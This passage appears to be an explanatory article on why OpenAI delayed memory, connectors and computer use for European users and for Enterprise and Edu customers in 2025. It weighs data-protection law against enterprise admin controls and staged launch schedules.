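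In May 2025, Plus and Pro users in Europe got an improved version of memory that could refer to past chats, but it was off until they enabled it. Elsewhere, people who already used memory got the upgrade automatically. In June 2025, OpenAI announced a version for free users in Europe and elsewhere at the same time, but Europeans had to opt in. Asking for permission first let OpenAI offer memory in Europe without a separate launch. OpenAI didn't say that the law required the opt-in, but the GDPR's rules on consent and defaults are the obvious explanation.

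The launch of connectors, the predecessors of today's plugins, also fits this explanation. In June 2025, business customers worldwide could use them with deep research, ChatGPT's mode for longer reports, but Plus and Pro subscribers in Europe could not. With a company account, the employer takes on many of the duties that OpenAI would have with a personal account, so OpenAI may have found it easier to start with companies. Alternatively, it may have put its business customers first.

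### Why Enterprise and Edu had to wait

The April delay also affected Enterprise and Edu customers in the United States. European law can't easily explain the delay for these customers, since OpenAI could have excluded only the customers' European users.

Administrative controls are a more likely reason. OpenAI sells the Enterprise and Edu plans with audit logs, role-based permissions, and controls over where it stores data and for how long. These don't easily extend to memory files on employees' laptops. A bank that deletes chats after 30 days would want to know whether a memory could keep the same information longer, and how to turn the feature off for everyone.

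GitHub keeps memory in its coding assistant off for organizations until an administrator enables it, according to its *Managing Copilot Memory for an organization or enterprise*. OpenAI took a similar approach when it released Computer History to Business users in Europe, according to *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, the Indonesian edition of its release notes.

Enterprise customers also wait for features that don't involve memory. In May, OpenAI gave Edu accounts Appshots, which attach an app window to a Codex thread, but told Enterprise customers that support was "coming soon". A feature's release date for Edu may therefore differ from its date for Enterprise.

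### What changed by June

According to OpenAI's changelog, Enterprise users outside Europe got computer use in version 26.609 of the app in the second week of June. The European rollout followed within days. Both groups had waited about two months for the feature, which suggests that OpenAI was expanding its April release more generally in June. It may have wanted to fix early problems with fewer users first. In April, memory was still a preview and computer use didn't yet work on Windows.

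The default setting for memory doesn't seem to have changed. OpenAI's documentation from May described memory as off by default in general, and in June the company announced that it would be off by default in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland. The announcement may have repeated the general rule for a new audience, or OpenAI may have turned memory on for some users elsewhere without updating the documentation. Windows Report assumed that stricter European rules explained a difference in defaults, but as far as the documentation shows, American users had the same default.

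Data-protection law probably affected the timing, given how OpenAI had handled ChatGPT's memory in Europe and how many questions the features raise about other people's messages. But it's unlikely to be the only reason, because computer use reached Europe on the same day as memory, and Enterprise customers outside Europe also had to wait. An internal launch schedule that included legal review, technical work and administrator controls would fit all of these dates, though only OpenAI knows which of the three took longest.
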